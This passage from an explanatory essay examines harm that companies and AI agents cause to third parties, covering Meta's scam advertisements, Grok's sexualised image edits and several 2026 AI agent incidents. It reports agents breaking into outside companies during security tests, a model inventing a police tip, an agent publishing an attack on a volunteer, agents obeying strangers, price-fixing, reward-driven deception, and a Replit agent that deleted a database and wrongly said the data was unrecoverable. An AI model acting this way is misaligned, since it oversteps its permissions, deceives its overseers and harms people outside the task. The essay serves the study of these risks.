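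Meta charged advertisers more to win its auctions if it suspected them of fraud but they fell below the 95 per cent threshold. The surcharge resembles the tax Pigou proposed for harmful activities, except that Meta kept the money, which offset some of the revenue it lost by selling fewer scam advertisements. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

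According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. This cap, about $135 million in the first half of the year, included revenue lost when honest advertisements were blocked by mistake. It limited how much revenue Meta would give up to prevent violations, whereas a risk budget would limit the violations themselves. Harm to users could therefore keep growing without breaching any limit.

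Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support this. The company aimed to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025. A cut of that size would have been hard to make within a 0.15 per cent limit unless other advertisers bought most of the ad space left by banned ones.

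Meta's staff also compared the revenue with the likely fines. In one document, they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, they put revenue from the scam advertisements with the greatest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and wrote that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Meta's staff wrote this calculation down, whereas Shapira and Zingales had to reconstruct a similar one for DuPont from scattered records.

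The harm was probably larger than the revenue, since scammers would not keep buying advertisements that cost more than their victims lost. American prosecutors said in March 2025 that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a single stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Most of the victims have accounts with Meta, but they pay it nothing, and an individual user has no easy way to find out whether another platform is safer.

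Some harmful advertisements did not break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found only 23 per cent violated its policies. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". More reliable software would not have stopped them, just as it would not have stopped the false blocklist entry.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of Meta's approach. He called the 10.1 per cent estimate rough and too broad, because it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

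### What larger penalties did to Meta's choices

In 2024 Taiwan required large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser. According to Meta's staff, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government later said that advertisements for investment scams had fallen by 96 per cent, although it had introduced other measures, including its own software to scan Meta's advertisements.

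However, Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead. An internal document noted that this moved the revenue elsewhere and added, "This would go for harm as well." A penalty can therefore lead a company to protect people in one country by shifting harm to people in another.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and could reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8 per cent. Meta decided to verify them only where the law required it. Google, another large advertising company, chose differently. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of them.

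Meta also learned how regulators measured its performance. In Japan, officials searched its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which terms people used to find scam ads, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone argued that this was not misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. But officials who judged Meta by those searches would still have underestimated how many scams remained. The unannounced rechecks in Gujarat avoided a similar problem.

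The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of knowingly exposing users to fraud and profiting from scams. Meta rejects the allegations. A year later, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's suggested measures include verifying advertisers.

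Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That is more than Meta earned in a year from the riskiest scam advertisements. If its managers had expected a fine of that size in 2024, their comparison would have favoured stricter enforcement.

### Grok and the borders of the law

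X is Elon Musk's social network, and Grok is the chatbot built into it. In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to alter ordinary photographs of real people to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Users could take photographs from anywhere online, so many of the people pictured may never have used X.

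The research group AI Forensics examined images from posts mentioning Grok over the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

X first limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, but the limit applied only to edits requested in a public reply to Grok, according to TechSpot. Free users could still edit images on X's desktop site, in its phone app or in the separate Grok app.

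On 14 January 2026, X announced two stricter limits, which DW quotes. The Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, whoever asked. X would also stop users generating new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

The first limit went further than the law required in many countries, while the second matched the law exactly. Musk said at the time that Grok was meant to obey the laws of any country or state it operated in.

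Limits based on location normally depend on where the user is, not where the person in the picture lives. British law could therefore protect a British woman from a user in London but not from one in a country with no such law, even though the image would humiliate her just as much.

A control that follows the law also has the law's gaps. Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post. But the law firm Katten notes that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

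The new limits did not work everywhere at first. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images with an edit button on X, although X had restricted image editing through Grok to subscribers. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform. This suggests that the company had not cleaned up existing images, but it does not prove that users could still get round the January limits, since hosting an image is different from making one.

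The company first answered reporters' questions about the images with "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press article *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). By the time X announced the new limits, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and California had opened an investigation.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, called the new limits "a welcome development" but continued its inquiry (Ofcom, 2026). The case was still open in mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Before making a final decision against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional one and let the company respond. The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved in early December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect. Neither investigation had led to a fine by then, almost a year after the images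 appeared.

European law already required X to assess the risks its service posed to society. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for letting firms write their own safety plans depends on firms examining their real risks, and X's reports omitted Grok, one of its largest.

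### How deliberate each choice was

The evidence that a company knowingly accepted harm to other people for its own gain is strongest for Meta. Its staff compared revenue from scams with the likely fines, and its managers capped the revenue that Meta could lose by enforcing its rules against them. Reuters chose which documents to describe, and Meta may have others that are more favorable to it. But in his published replies, Stone mainly disputes the size of the figures and the firmness of the cap, not whether anyone made the comparison.

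Uber's case looks more like neglect. The delay was deliberate, but Uber had a safety reason for it, and the NTSB's account contains no sign that anyone weighed pedestrians' lives against profit. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The decision to put one person in each car comes closer to trading safety for profit, because it allowed more testing with the same staff. But a death was likely to cost Uber a lot, so even a manager who cared only about the company should have wanted better braking and closer supervision.

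This affects which remedy is likely to work. A larger expected fine gives Meta a reason to change its rules, as it did in Taiwan. A larger fine would have had less effect on Uber, which already had strong reasons to prevent a fatal crash but did not examine its own safeguards closely enough. An independent safety review before the tests might have helped more.

X set part of its control to match the law. This has some merit, since elected lawmakers arguably have a better claim than Musk to decide which images a country should allow. But it leaves people unprotected wherever the law does not yet cover what the technology can do. X also seems to have neglected the risk before January, when it had few safeguards to adjust.

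### Failures that nobody investigates

Uber, Meta and X appear here because their controls failed and someone found out. These cases show that companies can choose settings that harm other people, but not how often they do. Before the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the route through Tempe about 50,000 times. Someone who studied only those trips might have judged the braking rule safe, though it will probably seem reckless to anyone who looks only at the final trip. To estimate how often such controls fail, researchers would need to choose a sample of companies before knowing which of them had caused harm.

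Failures caused by overly lax controls also get more publicity than those caused by overly strict ones, so they will make up most of any collection of scandals. A pedestrian's death leads to a federal investigation, but a car that brakes for a shadow usually only inconveniences the driver behind. Few reporters would notice if Meta wrongly banned a bakery's advertisements.

Controls that work attract even less attention, such as the automatic braking on the car that killed Herzberg. The system could detect pedestrians, and Volvo made it standard on the 2017 XC90 although American regulators did not require it. The car's owner pays for the sensors and may have to put up with an occasional needless stop to protect pedestrians, who pay nothing. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy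 or hit it at a much lower speed.

Volvo had selfish reasons too, since it sells cars on their reputation for safety and most drivers want to avoid hitting people. But ratings alone do not explain the decision, because Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings, had not yet introduced its test of automatic braking for pedestrians when it last tested the XC90.

Uber and Volvo both said their two systems could not safely run at the same time. The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After Herzberg's death, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's command would take priority. When testing resumed nine months later, the Volvo's emergency brakes stayed on.

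## Harm that AI agents have done to third parties

In 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, sent the police an invented witness report, and published an attack on a volunteer programmer. Most of the documented cases happened while a developer was testing a model, so the same company was both developer and deployer.

### Companies that agents broke into

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well models can exploit software weaknesses. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck looked for the answers online and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find them.

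OpenAI relied on isolating the agents from the internet to protect outsiders, and no other control stopped them once they got past that barrier. It had deliberately left off some of the safeguards that its public products have, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But OpenAI also failed to run the software it used elsewhere to check agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, even though a monitor that only alerts staff would not have lowered the test scores. OpenAI later found that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

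The models did not reliably restrain themselves. One agent paused after noting in its reasoning that the task did not call for unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". Other agents declined to take part.

OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services. The company opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service. OpenAI may have acted only when its own systems suffered, but poor communication between teams could explain the delay just as well. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know how the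 agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the internet connected. The instructions also set no limits on which systems the models could attack, so the supposed lack of internet access was the only protection for outsiders.

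One model obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third stopped its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real.

At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the way it had run the tests. In a later assessment, it put more blame on the models, finding that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. When researchers replayed parts of the software package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

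In a simulated test with similar features, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Despite this large improvement, a company that relied on the newer models' judgement alone would still be taking a considerable risk with other people's systems. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the rates might differ on the real internet.

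Meta disclosed a similar case in August. The company said one of its models "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" after the contractor Irregular accidentally gave it internet access, according to CTV News. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to The News.

### Who bore the cost

Hugging Face had to clean up after an attack it had done nothing to invite. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. Staff worked around the clock to remove the intruders and replace the credentials. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, they rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, partly because they could not tell whether leftover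 code came from the test or was real malicious software. Hugging Face also advised its users, who had no part in the test, to replace their access tokens and review their accounts, which took up a little of their time.

The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

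The incident also cost OpenAI money and delayed its research. Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help researchers develop defences, and for full records of what the agents had done. He did not ask for damages. TechSpot reported soon afterwards that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. Without a figure for Hugging Face's costs, we cannot tell whether OpenAI lost more than Hugging Face did.

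The developers' changes since then protect outsiders more directly. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic has also set conditions that contractors must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

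These responses went far beyond any compensation either company had paid, which supports the view that publicity and the threat of regulation can make a firm take harm to strangers into account. Hugging Face was also an unusually well-placed victim, because it noticed the attack, had the skill to reconstruct it, and could get the whole industry's attention.

### An invented police tip

Another Anthropic test went wrong much as the blocklist case did, when the agent sent an outside body a claim that nobody had checked. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. Although the website gave no description of a suspect, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area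 and asked the police to get in touch.

Anthropic had rules that covered outsiders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report, which says the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests. Like policy software that allows every action no rule forbids, the instructions would have prevented these submissions only if Anthropic had thought of tip forms and visa forms in advance. A ban on submitting any form would have covered both.

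The tip seems to have done little harm, mainly because the police department's email system flagged it as spam and nobody investigated it. If a detective had believed it, the police might have wasted time or suspected an innocent person who lived nearby. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its records on 28 September, ten weeks later.

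The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Stanciuc notes that the White House then told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

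### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution and had set this simple task aside for newcomers. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's history as a programmer and published a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

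The agent's owner later said anonymously that he hadn't asked for the post or read it before it appeared. He had told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but also, in cruder words, not to be obnoxious or leak private information. That last instruction could have protected strangers, but it was too vague for software to enforce, and the agent could publish without anyone's approval.

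Shambaugh could defend himself in public, and the agent posted an apology. But he could not find out who ran it until the owner came forward. In terms of the earlier formula, the chance of tracing the harm was close to zero, so the owner had little financial reason to supervise the agent. A company with a reputation to protect would probably have been more careful about what its agent published, though mainly about insults that readers could connect to the company.

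### Agents that take orders from strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures of this kind. They set up six agents, four built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, as well as its own virtual computer, email account and long-term memory. The agents could talk to people, and sometimes to other agents, on the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, many by posing as ordinary strangers or as an owner.

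Several of the eleven reported failures mainly hurt the agent's owner. One agent wanted to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Others got stuck in loops that wasted computing power.

Some cases could hurt other people. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information from emails, which can affect anyone who has written to the owner or is mentioned in an email. In another case, agents spread libellous claims among themselves. If the fraud agent could receive such messages, a stranger might be able to get an innocent person blocklisted without accessing the payments company's software.

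The agents had almost no runtime policies to stop any of this. The researchers let them use their tools without restriction and edit their own instructions, so the study cannot show how well a policy engine would have worked. It also gives no failure rates, because one success is enough to prove that an attack is possible. The agents resisted some attempts, refusing to help fake an email's sender or to tamper with data.

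### How the cases came to light

Apart from Hugging Face, few of the organisations affected by the developers' tests seem to have detected the harm themselves. Anthropic also missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in its first search. It found the break-in while gathering records for an outside review, then scanned about 481 million more records and found no other case as serious.

Known cases come disproportionately from companies that keep detailed records, search them and publish what they find. An ordinary deployer may do none of these things, so its agents' mistakes may never reach a database of AI incidents.

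Incidents that do reach a database can still be recorded badly. An OECD monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports has two entries that appear to describe the same break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the model modified the victim's systems. If both describe the same incident, a researcher who counted entries would count it twice and could classify it as either harmless or harmful.

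The evidence could also make agents look more dangerous than they are in normal use. The security tests instructed models to attack something and removed many of their usual safeguards. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, but that rate is almost useless for predicting how an agent that processes invoices will behave. The police tip is more relevant to ordinary deployers, because the model was only filling in web pages. The Matplotlib agent was the only one operating outside a test or experiment, and a private individual ran it. None of these cases shows a company's agent harming a stranger during ordinary business.

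### Harm that appears only in totals

Some harm would not show up in the record of any single action. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), by researchers at the AI research lab of the bank Santander, shows how a bank's agents could each pass their own checks while the bank as a whole treats a group of applicants unfairly.

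Their example concerns people with short credit histories, such as young adults and recent immigrants. Suppose that these applicants are just as likely to repay as everyone else, but that the bank is less certain about each of them. A cautious agent subtracts points for uncertainty and approves anyone who still has at least 600. If true scores in both groups average 650, with a standard deviation of 50, the results might look like this:

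| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Points subtracted for uncertainty | 20 | 60 |
| True score needed for approval | 620 | 660 |
| Share of applicants approved | 73% | 42% |

The bank checks whether the agent gives two applicants with the same adjusted score the same decision. It always does, so it passes every time. The gap between the groups is visible only in their approval rates, which a rejected applicant cannot compare because she sees only her own result.

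Although the paper is about groups of agents, this example needs only one. It shows that the bank chose a check that could not detect the problem. Having several agents makes matters worse if they rely on the same information. Suppose five lenders each reject 58 per cent of applicants with short histories. The share rejected by all five would be only about 7 per cent if the lenders' decisions were unrelated, but 58 per cent if they all used the same credit file in the same way.

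The paper's simulations reproduce this kind of exclusion. In a second simulation, a monitor that compared the agents' overall behaviour with what the bank expected raised the alarm earlier than one that waited for a forbidden outcome. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues built both simulations to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim to have measured discrimination at any bank. Applicants are second parties, and fair-lending law gives banks a reason to watch approval rates. People on a fraud blocklist may have no comparable protection from a pattern nobody measures.

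AI also creates small burdens for the people who run free software and public websites. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. He wrote that the share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from over 15 per cent to below 5 per cent, so his volunteers had to read at least 20 reports to find one real flaw, up from six or seven. Banks burden investigators in the same way when they file too many reports of money laundering.

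Crawlers, the programs that collect data for AI, have placed a similar burden on websites. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of these crawlers. Automated programs accounted for 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that cost the most to serve. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that one crawler had cost it more than $5,000 in a month.

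Many of these programs are simple crawlers and many of the reports came from people using chatbots, so the figures do not measure the effect of agents alone. AI tools have also benefited outsiders. In 2025 curl's developers fixed about 50 bugs that a researcher had found with such tools, which helped everyone who uses curl. But a deployer would normally limit the number of steps its agent may take based on its own computing bill, not the bills of the websites the agent visits.

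### Agents under pressure to perform

The break-ins began with agents trying too hard to pass a test, and a business target could have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 40 workplace tasks, each with a target that is easier to meet by breaking a rule. In one, an agent that schedules vaccine deliveries can improve its punctuality by falsifying records of drivers' rest, which would endanger other road users. Each task has one version that orders the agent to achieve the result and another that only ties its performance to the target.

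Across twelve models, the share of runs in which the model broke the rules ranged from 1.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Nine of the models had rates of 30 to 50 per cent. When later asked to judge their own actions, models often rated them as unethical. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact rates are out of date, but the wide range still suggests that a deployer can greatly reduce this risk by choosing its model carefully. It also means that a deployer cannot protect outsiders just by writing a rule into an agent's instructions, because something other than the model has to enforce the rule.

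Competition for customers can also change a model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience, then trained the models on the versions that the audience preferred. The best improvement in each area came with more deception, even though the instructions told the models to be truthful:

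| Task | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative increases. If 10 pitches in 100 had been deceptive before training, a 14 per cent rise would be a modest change, to about 11. The increase on social media was much larger, and the victims there would include people who had never dealt with the company. However, the audience was another language model, and real customers might notice deception more often or punish it more severely. A company that sells to the same people repeatedly would also have more reason to be honest than a model rewarded for one sale at a time.

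In other experiments, agents running competing businesses cooperated at their customers' expense. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run rival vending machines in a simulation and email one another. In a test published in February 2026, the company told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The model persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also promised a customer a refund and did not pay it.

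Agents can keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told pricing agents built on GPT-4 to pursue long-term profit. The agents soon charged more than competing firms normally would, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged.

More recent models can still behave this way. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test and justified it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, so a real company would have a strong reason to forbid it. But each price might pass a policy engine's checks. To detect a conspiracy, the engine would need to read the agent's messages to its competitors or, where no messages exist, compare prices across the market.

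### Accidents that mainly hurt the deployer

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Despite his instructions to change nothing without permission, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin noticed quickly, knew which company to blame, and told a large audience on social media. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

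Landymore's *Panic Stations* describes a similar accident inside Meta. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and sensitive user data ended up exposed to people who were not authorised to see it. The users were second parties, and a leak of their data is one of the risks that firms most often write policies about.

A firm that protects itself from such accidents will sometimes protect third parties as well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to isolate its tests better. But the invented murder tip did not damage Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic found it only because it was searching its records for unintended behaviour.

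## Ways to put third parties into an agent's rules

A firm that wants its agents to avoid harming outsiders can build that aim into its policy engine's calculation. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, the firm maximises the value of its agents' tasks while keeping expected policy violations within a budget, so harm to outsiders counts only if it violates a policy. The firm could instead subtract a penalty for that harm from the task value, set a separate budget for it, or forbid certain actions outright.

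### Charging the agent for harm

The first change subtracts outsiders' losses from the value of each task:

maximise E[Σ(u − w × h)] subject to E[Σv_T] ≤ B

Here u is the value of the task in dollars, h is the harm it does to people outside the firm, and w is the weight the firm gives that harm. If w is 1, a dollar lost by a stranger counts as much as a dollar lost by the firm.

In the blocklist example, listing a real thief saves the payments company $200, and a false listing costs its victim $2,000. If p is the probability of fraud and w is the weight given to the victim's loss, the agent should list someone when 200p > w × 2,000(1 − p). The higher the weight, the surer the agent has to be before it lists someone.

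| Weight on outsiders' harm | Probability of fraud needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 | 91% |

The first row matches the company's existing threshold, because it expects to pay 2 per cent of its victims' losses.

A weight still allows a large gain for the company to outweigh a stranger's loss. If a thief could cost the company $20,000 instead of $200, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent even with a weight of 1. That is right if we add up everyone's dollars, but few people would agree to be listed as fraudsters on a one-in-eleven chance of being guilty because someone else had a lot of money at stake.

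The company could also game the estimate of harm. If it assumed that a false listing cost the victim only $200, a weight of 1 would produce a threshold of 50 per cent. Any type of harm it left out would count as zero.

### A separate budget

The second change leaves the value of tasks alone and adds another limit:

maximise E[Σu] subject to E[Σv_T] ≤ B and E[Σh] ≤ B_out

B_out is the most harm to outsiders that the firm will accept across all its agents' tasks. The firm can apply the same idea to a single action. Suppose the payments company decides that the expected harm to any person it lists may not exceed $200. Then

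(1 − p) × $2,000 ≤ $200

so the probability of fraud must be at least 90 per cent. If the agent were only 80 per cent sure, the expected harm would be $400, and the engine would hold the entry until the agent found better evidence. This threshold stays the same however much the thief might cost the company.

The limit on each entry matters because the company could meet a limit on the average while treating some people unfairly. It could list 90 people who were certainly thieves and ten against whom it had no evidence, and the average expected harm would still be $200. The company would also need a limit on the total, because a limit on each entry does not restrict the number of entries. If the agent made 50,000 entries, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, about 5,000 would be false, and the people wrongly listed would lose $10 million.

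The company would also need to decide what happens when it uses up the total, a question Kaptein and colleagues leave open for their own budget. If it reached an annual limit in October, it would have to either raise the limit or stop listing even obvious thieves until January.

The easiest number to game is p, because it comes from the company's own fraud model. If the model gave p as 92 per cent for a group of suspects of whom only 80 per cent were thieves, every entry would pass and the true expected harm would be twice the limit. The company would have little reason to correct this overconfidence. An outside auditor who investigated a random sample of entries, as in the Gujarat experiment, could expose the error.

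A fixed limit also leaves out benefits to other people. In the earlier example where each correct listing saves other firms $800, an entry that is 80 per cent likely to be right has an expected benefit of $800 and an expected harm of $400. The limit would still block it, and the other firms would lose the savings.

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines a similar choice, between charging firms for pollution and limiting how much they emit. When the regulator is unsure what cleanup will cost firms, a charge tends to work better if each extra unit of pollution does about as much harm as the last, and a limit tends to work better if the harm rises steeply. By that reasoning, a weight suits false listings, because the thousandth victim loses about as much as the first. A limit suits an agent that sends requests to other people's websites, because the first million requests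 may do no damage and the next million may crash the server.

### A fixed prohibition

The third change is to forbid an action regardless of its value. Kaptein and colleagues write ordinary access permissions as a policy that returns 0 for an allowed type of action and 1 for anything else. The payments company could use the same form to forbid any entry based on a single address match. The engine would only have to identify the action and count the matches, without estimating harm or probability.

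In the budget formula, a score of 1 counts as one expected violation, so a firm with a budget of 3 could still allow the action. The engine therefore has to block forbidden actions regardless of how much of the budget remains.

Some firms already work this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30 per cent and may not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos was mostly protecting its own systems, but the same three tests would count heavily against automatic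 blocklist entries, because a mistake can get someone's bank account closed before anyone corrects it.

Prohibitions are most useful when the harm is serious and the forbidden action is rarely worthwhile. Forbidding all blocklist entries would be too broad, because most name real thieves.

An agent may get around a prohibition without anyone at the firm intending it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. For example, a fraud agent that could not write to the blocklist might email its suspicions directly to several banks. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to keep every step below the threshold while reaching a forbidden result. In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that current agents would not do this, but called the assumption fragile. The assumption looks even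 weaker after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment that July.

### Where the estimates could come from

Setting a weight or a budget requires working out whom the agent could hurt and how badly. European law already requires many firms to write impact assessments that cover part of this.

Under EU and British law, a firm must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment must consider everyone whose data the firm uses, customer or not, so it would cover the woman on the blocklist. If a high risk remains after the planned safeguards, the firm must consult the regulator before it starts.

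The EU AI Act also requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must list the groups of people the system is likely to affect, the specific harms each group could suffer, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the payments company would probably not have to write an assessment, though a lender that used the blocklist in its credit scores might have to.

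ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It has the widest scope of the three, and a firm that followed it could include in its assessment the loan applicants who each lose ten minutes to an extra document check.

| Assessment | Who must do it | Whose interests it must cover | Consultation of affected people |
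|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Firms whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | People whose data the firm uses | "Where appropriate", with exceptions for commercial interests and security |
| Fundamental rights | Some deployers of high-risk AI | Groups the system is likely to affect | Encouraged in the Act's preamble but not required |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Individuals, groups and society | Left to the organisation |

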